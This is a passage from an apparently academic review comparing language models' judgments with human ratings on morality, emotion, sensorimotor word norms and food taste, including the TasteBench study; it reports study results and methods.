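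That gap probably overstates how much Delphi had learned about morality that GPT-4 had not. Delphi was trained on judgments from the same collection, in the same format. The format matters, since GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers put examples in its prompt. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned much of what it needed in earlier training. Dillion's team found that GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi on the 464 scenarios, where the task was to rate acts on a continuous scale.

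The researchers also wrote 259 situations that added context to a simple act. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When the context changed, its labels always moved in the same direction as people's judgments, and by the same amount 74.5% of the time.

Delphi sometimes failed badly. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes an account in which the model judged that torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but that doing so "if others don't see it" was okay. It also accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Many people have written that creating jobs is good, but few have needed to write that jobs do not excuse genocide, so the model may have given too much weight to the phrase about jobs. In a separate test of about 8,000 statements about human rights, Delphi denied a right to some group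 in 1.3% of cases, most often to poor or homeless people. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed the wording from people *have* a right to people *should have* it, so some of the apparent prejudice may have been a description of the world as it is.

Schröder's team made the test harder by changing a few words in each of its 30 scenarios to alter the meaning. For example, "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". The team asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Correlations between the models and people fell from nearly 1 to between about 0.5 and 0.64.

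The design explains part of the drop. Many human ratings moved toward the middle of the scale, so a model could no longer score well just by separating good from bad. Some of the new sentences are absurd, such as one about an elderly mosquito and an elevator, and a model that has learned to ignore typing errors might reasonably treat *mosquito* as one. But other new sentences are sensible. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, with an average rating of 2.60, and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated both almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81.

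In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about a related judgment, whether someone has broken a rule. Their scenarios separate a rule's wording from its purpose. If a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbances, a blind customer with a well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, while a customer with a disruptive monkey violates only the purpose. They wrote new versions of four published scenarios after the training cutoffs of four models, and collected ratings of the old and new versions from 115 people.

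Wording and purpose both influenced every model's answers, as they did people's, in the old and new versions. People also relied slightly less on the wording in the new versions, which nobody had predicted, and all four models changed in the same direction. Memorized survey results could not produce that pattern. The new versions are still fairly close to the old ones, with a parrot in place of the monkey, so the experiment shows only that models can extend a judgment to a similar case.

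These two experiments are reasonably consistent. The rule scenarios were new but meant what they appeared to mean, while Schröder's sentences closely resembled familiar ones with a different meaning. Newness alone seems to cause fewer errors than a misleading resemblance. The models that failed on the reworded sentences are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may well interpret such sentences more accurately.

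### Contested cases and lost variety

Moral arguments leave a great deal of text, so one might expect models to know contested cases especially well. To test this, Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite the Reddit dilemmas in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. They asked each of ten models for a verdict on a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and computed

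$$\Delta = |p_{\text{people}} - p_{\text{model}}|$$

where each *p* is the share of answers that call the behavior acceptable. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25. Agreement was good where nearly everyone gave the same verdict. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

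Despite this decline, the models may understand contested cases as well as uncontested ones. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% agree, although it identifies the majority correctly both times. The gap grows because people disagree more while the model keeps giving the same verdict. Such a model might still be able to estimate, if asked, that about half of readers would object.

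Several other studies have found this loss of variety. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 but could not analyze six of them, because the model repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to questions that people disagree on. They called this the "correct answer" effect. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Among bilingual students, 26.9% chose to push a man into its path, 34% to flip a switch and 39.2% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet both chose the switch.

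One possible explanation for the lost variety in models' answers is temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Nunes and colleagues set each model's temperature to match the variation in people's answers as closely as possible. Two of the four models still varied only about half as much as people, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.57 compared with 1.16. The other two came closer, and their difference from people was not statistically significant. Temperature therefore explains only some of the lost variety.

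Russo's team also found little benefit from telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender. The model's answers then matched people's slightly less well than the best models' ordinary answers did. Pooling different models' answers reduced the gap to 0.22, which is still large.

The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Russo's team sorted these values into 60 categories. The ten most common in each group accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's, though the two lists shared nine values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, four times its share among people. When the researchers gave the models values that people tend to raise about a topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64.3%. The method relied on human explanations the researchers had already collected, but the improvement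 suggests that models can produce a wider range of moral views than they usually do.

More capable models are not reliably closer to people on such questions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared the choices of models and people about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest, at a distance of 0.6 from human preferences, while most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

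### Moral opinion across countries

An average can also be accurate for one population and wrong for another. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The researchers asked the models to estimate the average person's answers in each country, which avoids the problem of repeated answers. The survey covered concerns such as care, equality, loyalty and purity, each on a scale from one to five (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

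The models overestimated how strongly people hold these concerns in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated how strongly people hold them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The underestimates remained when the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages, so translation was not the main cause. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Cultural Diversity* (2026) likewise concludes that fluency in many languages does not guarantee that a model matches local moral views.

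This is roughly what we would expect if models depend on written judgments, since people in some countries publish far more of them than people in others. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, also suggests that models may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom. However, those countries also tend to be wealthier, and Atari thinks the later training of chatbots contributes to the errors too. The human sample may also be biased, because people who answer online surveys may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their country.

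Models have improved at this task. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that many earlier or smaller models had near-zero or negative correlations with national moral attitudes. More advanced, instruction-tuned models did substantially better, but they still did best for Western, wealthy and democratic countries.

### A bias that does not come from the text

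Some differences between models and people probably have little to do with what people write. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative US sample of 285 people. In nine dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, and the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing.

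People have this bias toward inaction too, so in principle the models could have learned it from text and exaggerated it. But most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question, which people did not. If an employee asks whether she should report her employer, and then whether she should keep quiet, a model that answers "no" both times contradicts itself. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a second experiment with 474 people and in a third with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

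In their last experiment, the team compared three versions of Meta's model Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version that Meta had adjusted for use as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this adjustment did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on answers from psychology experiments. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that the chatbot adjustment produced the biases, not learning from text. A chatbot's bad score on a moral test is therefore weak evidence that the judgment is missing from text.

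### Ratings of emotion

Text contains emotional judgments in much the same way. People name their feelings and describe what caused them, and words such as *funeral* and *birthday* usually appear near others that make their emotional character obvious. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' ratings of words and images from published collections with people's ratings. Each model completed every rating task 20 times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

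When GPT-4o rated words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for how pleasant a word is, but only 0.79 for arousal, meaning how excited or calm the word makes a person feel. Across all the models, the correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 for happiness and from 0.59 to 0.81 for arousal. Repeated runs of the same model again differed less from each other than people did.

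Arousal may be harder because it is closer to the body. A racing heart is part of being excited, and people may mention it less often than they say that something made them happy. People may also agree less about arousal, which would lower its noise ceiling, but Ogg and colleagues do not report one. GPT-4o did about as well on arousal for one set of photographs (0.81) as for words, so seeing what was being rated did not close the gap. Even the lower scores are fairly high, so arousal is a poor example of a judgment that text fails to convey.

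### When the verdict depends on how much something hurts

Some moral judgments depend partly on physical pain. For example, whether a punishment is cruel depends partly on how much it hurts. If models misjudge pain, they should misjudge these moral questions too. Three of the reworded scenarios from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* change the amount of harm. The fourth row of the table is for comparison, because its change is unrelated to pain.

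| Change in the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Lashing a pony with a whip → with a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |
| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours → for two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Shaking a baby until it has brain damage → shaking a doll until it breaks | −3.49 → −1.62 | −4.00 → −3.46 |
| Campaigning to free the wrongfully convicted → the rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

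GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same verdict on lashing a pony with a whip as with a blade of grass, and its verdict did not change when wrongful convictions became rightful ones. A general insensitivity to small changes in wording explains both results, so the first need not reflect a lack of information about pain. People still disapproved of lashing the pony with grass, perhaps because they objected to the owner's anger as well as to the pain. A better test would describe the same act with many degrees of pain, in sentences that do not resemble a familiar scenario, and check whether the model's verdicts change as people's do.

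A model can often judge a harm without estimating the pain it causes. Writers tend to describe serious harms with words that already imply a verdict, such as *torture* or *brain damage*. People have also argued in print about less dramatic harms, such as making shop cashiers stand all day, and a model can learn what most of them concluded. It would have more trouble if the shop offered a padded mat and a chair for ten minutes every hour. Few people have argued about that exact arrangement, and whether it is acceptable depends largely on how much the cashiers' legs and backs still hurt.

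## Ratings of words for sense and movement

To judge how tiring a shift at the till is, a model needs to know at least that standing uses the legs and can strain the back. Psychologists have measured this basic bodily knowledge for tens of thousands of words, so it is one of the easiest kinds to use for comparing models with people on the senses and movement.

### How people rate a word

Sensorimotor norms are average ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense and each part of the body. Lynott, Connell and colleagues collected the largest set, the Lancaster norms, from 3,500 people, who rated 39,707 English words and phrases. In one task, raters say how much they experience the concept through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sensing of states inside the body. In another, they say how much they experience it by performing an action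 with the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. Each rating is from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly).

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings of the same eleven dimensions from Mandarin speakers. These are the averages for the words meaning *breakfast* and *longing*:

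| Dimension | *Breakfast* | *Longing* |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 3.60 | 1.45 |
| Hearing | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| Taste | 4.50 | 0.55 |
| Smell | 3.90 | 0.50 |
| Touch | 2.70 | 1.05 |
| Interoception | 2.95 | 4.15 |
| Leg or foot | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Hand or arm | 2.65 | 0.85 |
| Mouth or throat | 3.80 | 1.05 |
| Head | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Torso | 1.45 | 0.65 |

The high interoception rating for *longing* shows that raters count emotions as feelings inside the body. Interoception was the strongest dimension for 39% of the Mandarin words, far more than could refer to sensations like hunger or nausea. A model can therefore score well on interoception by recognizing words for emotions and other mental states, which are common in text, even if it has learned little about physical sensations such as stomach cramps.

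### Asking models for ratings

Researchers compare models with these norms in two ways. One is to give a model the raters' instructions and record the rating it produces. The other is to fit a formula that predicts a word's rating from its word vector, the list of coordinates the model assigns to that word. This second method measures how much information about the ratings the vectors contain, whether or not the model would use it when prompted for a rating.

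In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, to rate 4,442 words that appear in both the Lancaster norms and the Glasgow norms, a collection of ratings for qualities less directly linked to the senses. The comparison included seven of these qualities: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal, dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel), size, association with men or women, concreteness, and imageability (how easy something is to picture). The models at first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

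Agreement with people was strongest for the Glasgow qualities, weaker for the senses and generally weakest for movement. The preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4's median rank correlation was 0.77 for the Glasgow qualities and 0.57 for the eleven sensorimotor dimensions. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

The two groups overlap more than the medians suggest. In the published version, GPT-4 scored 0.93 for valence and concreteness, but its scores for arousal (0.64) and dominance (0.63) were lower than its scores for touch (0.76) and hand or arm actions (0.66).

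The size of the drop also depends on the model. Xu and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between words' profiles for the models matched those for people. For the OpenAI models, this match was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow qualities, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, and the senses and movement did not differ significantly.

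Xu and colleagues also compared how closely each model agreed with individual raters and how closely the raters agreed with one another. On taste, touch, vision, interoception and two of the five movement dimensions, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with raters less than raters agreed with one another. The other three models agreed less on every sense and every kind of movement. The phrase "not sensorimotor features" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4, although matching a typical rater is well short of predicting the average rating perfectly. The comparison for each sense used only 105 pairs of people, so it could have missed a small shortfall in GPT-4's agreement.

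Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest because people write about it less and because knowledge of it may depend more on having a body. Both reasons are plausible, but disagreement among people probably contributes too. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), 283 people rated words in sentences. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for movement. The lower agreement on movement leaves less for a model to predict. Disagreement cannot explain everything, since on three kinds of movement GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's less than people's ratings agreed with each other.

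A smaller problem is that the human raters saw a picture of the five body parts, while the models in Xu's study got a written description. Javier Conde's team left the movement ratings out of *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) for this reason. The picture probably matters little for a word like *kick*, but it may help people decide where the torso ends.

Human disagreement also affects the scores for taste and smell. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, collected ratings of 3,611 Lancaster words from four OpenAI models. GPT-4's rank correlation with people was only 0.47 for taste, but two groups of ten human raters also correlated with each other at 0.47. The noise ceiling is higher than that, however. The Spearman-Brown formula and a square root give the approximate ceilings in this table,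 on the assumption that the full panel had about twenty raters per word:

| Sense | Between two groups of raters | Ceiling | GPT-4 | GPT-4's share of the ceiling | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 76% | 0.44 |
| Hearing | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 76% | 0.69 |
| Touch | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Interoception | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Smell | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 68% | 0.58 |
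| Taste | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 59% | 0.48 |

Noise in the human ratings thus accounts for part of the low scores for taste and smell, but not all of them.

The models also tended to rate words too high and to link them to too many senses. GPT-4o's average rating for touch was 2.26, compared with 1.21 for people. It rated *teatime* 4.4 for taste and 2.9 for touch, while people rated it 2.67 and 1.29. Rank correlations do not detect such errors because they depend only on the order of the words.

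### Predicting ratings from word vectors

Word vectors provide a cleaner test of what text contains, because researchers can use vectors from models that never received an image. Chen and colleagues took vectors that Tencent had trained on Chinese web pages and news, which covered 2,859 of their 3,000 words. For each of the eleven dimensions, they fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize

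$$\sum_i (y_i - b - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for word *i* and $y_i$ is its human rating. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes the formula less likely to fit accidents of the particular words. The researchers divided the words into ten parts, fitted the formula to nine of them and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every word.

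The predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. The correlation was also high for hearing and low for smell. For *breakfast*, the formula predicted 3.04 for taste and 2.31 for smell. People gave it 4.50 and 3.90, so both predictions were too low, but they were still well above the scores of the average word in the collection, about 0.5 for taste and 0.6 for smell.

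An English study, *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026), seems to show the opposite. The researchers used 34,110 words and phrases to train a small neural network, SENSE, to predict Lancaster ratings from word vectors. With the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, its average squared error on new words was 0.016 or 0.017, depending on the vectors, compared with 0.028 for predicting the average rating every time. The errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for vision and hearing, and the researchers concluded that word patterns capture taste and smell well.

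The two studies disagree mainly because they use different measures. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, and more than 80% of the Mandarin words scored below 1 on each. A model can therefore keep its errors small by predicting a low number nearly every time. Rank correlation has a different weakness, because it depends heavily on the order of words whose ratings barely differ.

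Suppose people rate five words for taste: *justice* 0.1, *Tuesday* 0.2, *carpet* 0.3, *window* 0.4 and *soup* 4.5. A model predicts 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.0. It has learned that soup is the food, which is the only thing worth knowing here, and its predictions explain 97% of the variance in the ratings. But it has reversed the order of the other four words, so its rank correlation is zero.

The Mandarin results look like a milder version of this example. Taste and smell had the lowest rank correlations, but the predictions explained a comparatively large share of the variance. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rank correlations partly to a weak signal in the vectors, which would pull the regression's predictions toward the average. But a weak signal should also reduce the variance explained. It seems more likely that the vectors distinguish food words from other words fairly well but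 cannot order the other words, whose ratings may differ by little more than chance.

Gupta and colleagues also tested SENSE on invented words. They asked 281 students to choose the three words out of seven that best fitted a given sense or body part. *Crilollering*, for instance, was one of SENSE's words for hearing. The students' choices correlated significantly with SENSE's ratings on six of the eleven dimensions, most strongly for interoception, at 0.73.

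SENSE rated the made-up word *caeduseousness* high for interoception. Nobody has ever felt it, so the students and the model must both have relied on spelling. Students associated the letters *tion*, among others, with interoception, and many English words for states of mind, such as *frustration*, end in those letters. These ratings therefore partly measure knowledge about types of words, which text conveys very well.

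Training a chat model on human ratings can also reveal information that the model does not use when asked for ratings directly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Before training, its rank correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.08 for vision to 0.51 for the hand or arm. Afterward, they exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions, although taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the English scores.

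The training ratings covered none of the test words, so the model must have learned most of what it needed about those words before this training. The ratings probably gave it a better idea of how people use the scale. Its score before training also depended on how the researchers asked. Lee and colleagues used different words and instructions with the same version of GPT-4o-mini and got a correlation of 0.33 for vision.

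Chlapanis and colleagues found something similar in two of Google's Gemma 3 models. When asked for ratings, the models did much worse on the senses than on most other dimensions. But the researchers also found patterns of activity inside the models, called features, that tracked the human ratings, including those for the senses. Some features tracked the human ratings more closely than the models' own answers did. The researchers chose the best match from many candidates, which probably makes the features look better than they are. Even so, a poor answer to a rating question is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

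### Whether training on images helps

OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. Xu and colleagues used this difference to check whether the image-trained models improved most on the dimensions where images should matter. They correlated people's ratings on each dimension with people's ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but almost zero for taste and the torso. Across the dimensions, these correlations explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. In the preprint, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on vision, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5.

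This is suggestive, but OpenAI changed more than the images between the two models, and GPT-3.5 had far more room to improve on vision than on valence, where it already scored 0.90. GPT-4 also improved on taste, where images should help least. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual raters on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below, so something besides images must have contributed.

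GPT-4o also poses a problem for the image explanation. It can process audio and video as well as text and images, but Lee and colleagues found that it did no better than GPT-4 overall and much worse on vision (0.44 compared with 0.69). They assume that the two models are similar in size, but OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes. GPT-4o may well be smaller, since it cost a twelfth as much to process the same input.

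Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a better-controlled comparison. They tested 30 models, including pairs in which developers had built an image-trained model on top of a text-only one. One test used 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Across four matched pairs, the image-trained models scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The gain was slightly larger on visual questions (about 2.7 points) than on the others (about 1.4).

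In the other test, the researchers checked whether a model's vector for a word such as *small* was closer to *little* than to *big*. The text-only BERT did best, with 72%, while a version with image training scored 64%. The models often made mistakes when a word was spelled similarly to its opposite, as with *sugarless* and *sugary*.

Visual questions were also much harder for the models than questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 60% of the visual questions correctly and 92% of the rest, while people scored 85% and 88%. Many of the visual questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, whereas a typical taste question is which of four foods is least likely to be bitter. The gap therefore does not mean that text conveys taste better than sight. Newer models may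 score much higher.

Xu's and Yang's models had quite different tasks. Xu's had to predict how much people experience a word's meaning through sight, and many pictures of roses could plausibly help with that for the word "rose". Yang's tasks often required mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, which captioned pictures rarely show.

Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence that the tasks differ. When they trained GPT-4o-mini on Yang's questions, its ratings of words did not improve on five of the eleven dimensions. For touch, the correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but it reached 0.83 after training on ratings. Images may therefore help a model judge how visual a word is while adding little to its spatial reasoning. Giving the rating task to matched pairs like Yang's would test this more directly.

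Even if images help, other sensory data may not. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that vision contributes to the meanings of words, but ask whether hearing, taste and smell add anything beyond what language and vision already provide.

### What the ratings leave out

Sensorimotor norms measure how much a sense or body part is involved, not what the experience is like or whether anyone enjoys it. *Lemon*, *honey* and *cough syrup* are all taste words. A model can learn this about *lemon* without learning how much a particular person will like a lemon. Likewise, *stroll* and *marathon* both involve the legs, but a rating of leg involvement doesn't measure how tiring each one is or whether a given person could finish the marathon. Whether someone could finish depends on affordances, the actions that a situation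 allows a particular body to perform.

Ratings of single words also leave out context, which matters when people choose between options they have read about. Trott and Bergen collected ratings of 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. People's ratings of a word changed with the sentence. For example, touch is more relevant to a wooden table than to a data table. Ratings of a word on its own mostly reflected its more common meaning. GPT-4's ratings of the words in context agreed reasonably well with people's, so it could account for at least some of these differences.

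Of the ratings that Xu and colleagues studied, valence is the closest to liking, and it was one of the ratings that GPT-4 reproduced best. The models' difficulty with the senses and movement was therefore mostly in judging how much each sense or body part is involved, not whether something is good or bad. But valence is an average rating of a word. A single rating for *lemon* covers the fruit, the scent of a floor cleaner and a car that keeps breaking down. To predict how much people will enjoy a particular lemon tart, a model also needs information about the tart, such as how much sugar is in it.

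## Taste and smell

Even a recipe that gives the exact amount of sugar in a lemon tart leaves out much of what determines how the tart will taste. Most written descriptions of food are vaguer. A label lists ingredients in order of weight but usually omits the amounts, and a menu may give only the name of the dish.

### What a description of food leaves out

The basic tastes are sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, the savory taste of broth. When people say that food tastes good, they usually mean its flavor, which combines taste with smell, sight and touch (*Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation*, 2026). Flavor depends on several things that a description rarely mentions.

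Aroma depends partly on the concentration of compounds, and even amounts too small to smell can matter. *Associations of Volatile Compounds with Sensory Aroma and Flavor* describes an experiment in which Ito and Kubota used odorless solutions containing traces of aroma compounds. When they added another compound, in an amount too small to smell by itself, the solutions began to smell "astringent" or "heavy". A reader can't infer such effects from a label that mentions only "natural flavors".

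Texture also affects how food smells and tastes. Thickening a food can weaken its aroma even if the concentration of aroma compounds stays the same, according to work by Hort cited in *Evaluating Stabilizers Effects on Aroma Release Dynamics in Ice Cream*. *Beyond smell and taste* reports that soft textures can make food seem sweeter.

Food also has to release its aroma while people chew it, but releasing more does not always make the smell stronger. *Influence of Chewing Rate and Food Composition on in Vivo Aroma Release* reports that chocolate-hazelnut spread released more of certain aroma compounds when people ate it with bread or wafer, but they perceived those aromas as weaker. The researchers suggest that chewing may have drawn attention away from the smell.

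Ingredients can also change each other's effects. *See, Feel, Taste* describes a study by Labbe and colleagues in which adding vanilla flavoring made a cocoa drink taste sweeter and a caffeinated milk taste more bitter. The position of an ingredient can matter too. *Salt and Aroma Compound Distributions Influence Flavour Release and Temporal Perception* reports that layered flans with the same overall composition, which would have had identical labels, released their aroma differently depending on which layers contained the salt and aroma.

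A model can still learn about flavor from text because cooks and reviewers describe how food tastes. It can learn that a pinch of salt improves chocolate, for example, without knowing any chemistry. It will probably have more trouble with new products, which nobody has reviewed, and with small differences between similar products.

### Recipes, menus and tastings

The 2025 food study by Thomas and colleagues covered seven qualities, including tasters' satisfaction, which the best model predicted less well than a rule based on fat and salt. Across 495 pairs of products, the best model overall, OpenAI's o1-preview, was correct on 64%, compared with 67% for simple rules based on the nutrition label. For sweetness, the rule that the product with the larger share of sugar is sweeter was correct on 75% of pairs, more than any model.

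The models did better on meatiness than the rule of choosing the product with more protein. That rule was correct on only 48% of pairs, while o1-preview reached 66%. The model's knowledge of ingredients may have helped more here because no single nutrient reliably predicts meatiness. On overall satisfaction, o1-preview improved to 81% on the quarter of pairs that tasters had rated most differently, though the fat-and-salt rule reached 86% on those.

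The same study tested predictions about ordinary meals. In one test, the models compared 500 pairs of recipes from Food.com that had similar ingredients but significantly different average ratings. The best model picked the higher-rated recipe 64% of the time. Accuracy was similar on 58 newer pairs that another site published behind a paywall after the models' release, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result. The models did worse when the vegetarian recipe in a pair was more popular.

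In another test, people chose dishes from an imaginary restaurant's menu. Given only the dish titles, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 73% accurate at predicting which of two dishes people would order more often. Nobody tasted anything, so this is a described preference. People chose from text much like the text the model had, which probably made their choices easier to predict. But dishes on a menu differ more from each other than two plant-based burgers do, so the higher score is only weak evidence that choices made from text are easier to predict than reactions to eating.

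A model that ranks foods well might still rate all of them too highly. Torrico (2025), in *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 to imagine tasting 15 brownies, describe them, and score its descriptions out of 10. Every score was between 8.5 and 9.5. When citric acid replaced all the sugar, making up a fifth of the recipe, the brownie scored 9.5, the same as the standard recipe. A version with fish oil and worm meal scored 8.5.

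No human panel tasted these brownies, but people would probably have liked the first one less than the standard recipe. Torrico suggests that writing about food is mostly positive, which would make a model trained on it rate food too highly. The study's design probably also raised the scores, because the model scored its own flattering descriptions instead of the recipes. Some newer models also seem to rate food too highly. In *FoodSense* (2026), people's taste ratings for a set of food photographs averaged 3.88. Two of the general-purpose models averaged 4.47 and 4.49, but Google's Gemma 3 averaged 3.85.

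### TasteBench

TasteBench is a larger and harder test than the 2025 study. It uses more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods, collected by NECTAR, a nonprofit that runs blind tastings of alternatives to animal products. The foods are 121 meat substitutes and 94 dairy substitutes in 24 categories, such as bacon, burgers and milk. At least 100 people rated each food.

Thomas and colleagues paired each product with every other product in its category, which gave 935 pairs. For each pair, a model had to pick the product that tasters had found more similar to the animal version. This study included pairs with close ratings, so a score of 65% is more impressive than it would have been in the 2025 study, which left them out.

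The researchers tested two general-purpose models without training them on the ratings, and the better one was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also trained several smaller models on the ratings. The one they chose for the combined model was a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the probability that product *i* beats product *j* as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i-x_j)}}$$

where $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing product *i*, and the weights *w* come from the ratings of other products. The combined model adds this model's score for a product to Gemini's, with a weight on each that the researchers also fitted to the ratings.

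| Model | Information about the products | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ingredients | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ingredients and nutrition facts | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ingredients and photographs | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ingredients, nutrition facts and photographs | 62.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | All of these and molecular composition | 61.0% |
| Combined | Gemini with ingredients and photographs, plus Bradley-Terry | 68.3% |

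Gemini's best score was 65.4% with photographs and 62.2% with written information alone. The difference may be mostly noise, since adding the nutrition facts to the photographs lowered the score to 62.5%, and a repeat of the best setup gave 63.9%. Either way, most of Gemini's advantage over guessing seems to come from information that was available in writing.

The median taster ordered 65.0% of pairs the same way as the average of the other tasters. The combined model scored 66.1% on the same kind of pairs, about as good as one ordinary taster. Its 68.3% on all 935 pairs matches a panel of about two tasters. The researchers put the ceiling on accuracy at about 82.5%, based on how consistently the full panel ranks the products. The combined model's score is therefore a little over halfway from guessing to that ceiling.

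A single taster is easy to match because tasters agree so little with one another. Two tasters put a pair in the same order only 54.7% of the time, and the agreement measure mentioned earlier, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.077. The average of a large panel can still be reliable. If we treat 0.077 as the correlation *r* between two tasters, the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* tasters:

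$$\text{reliability}=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

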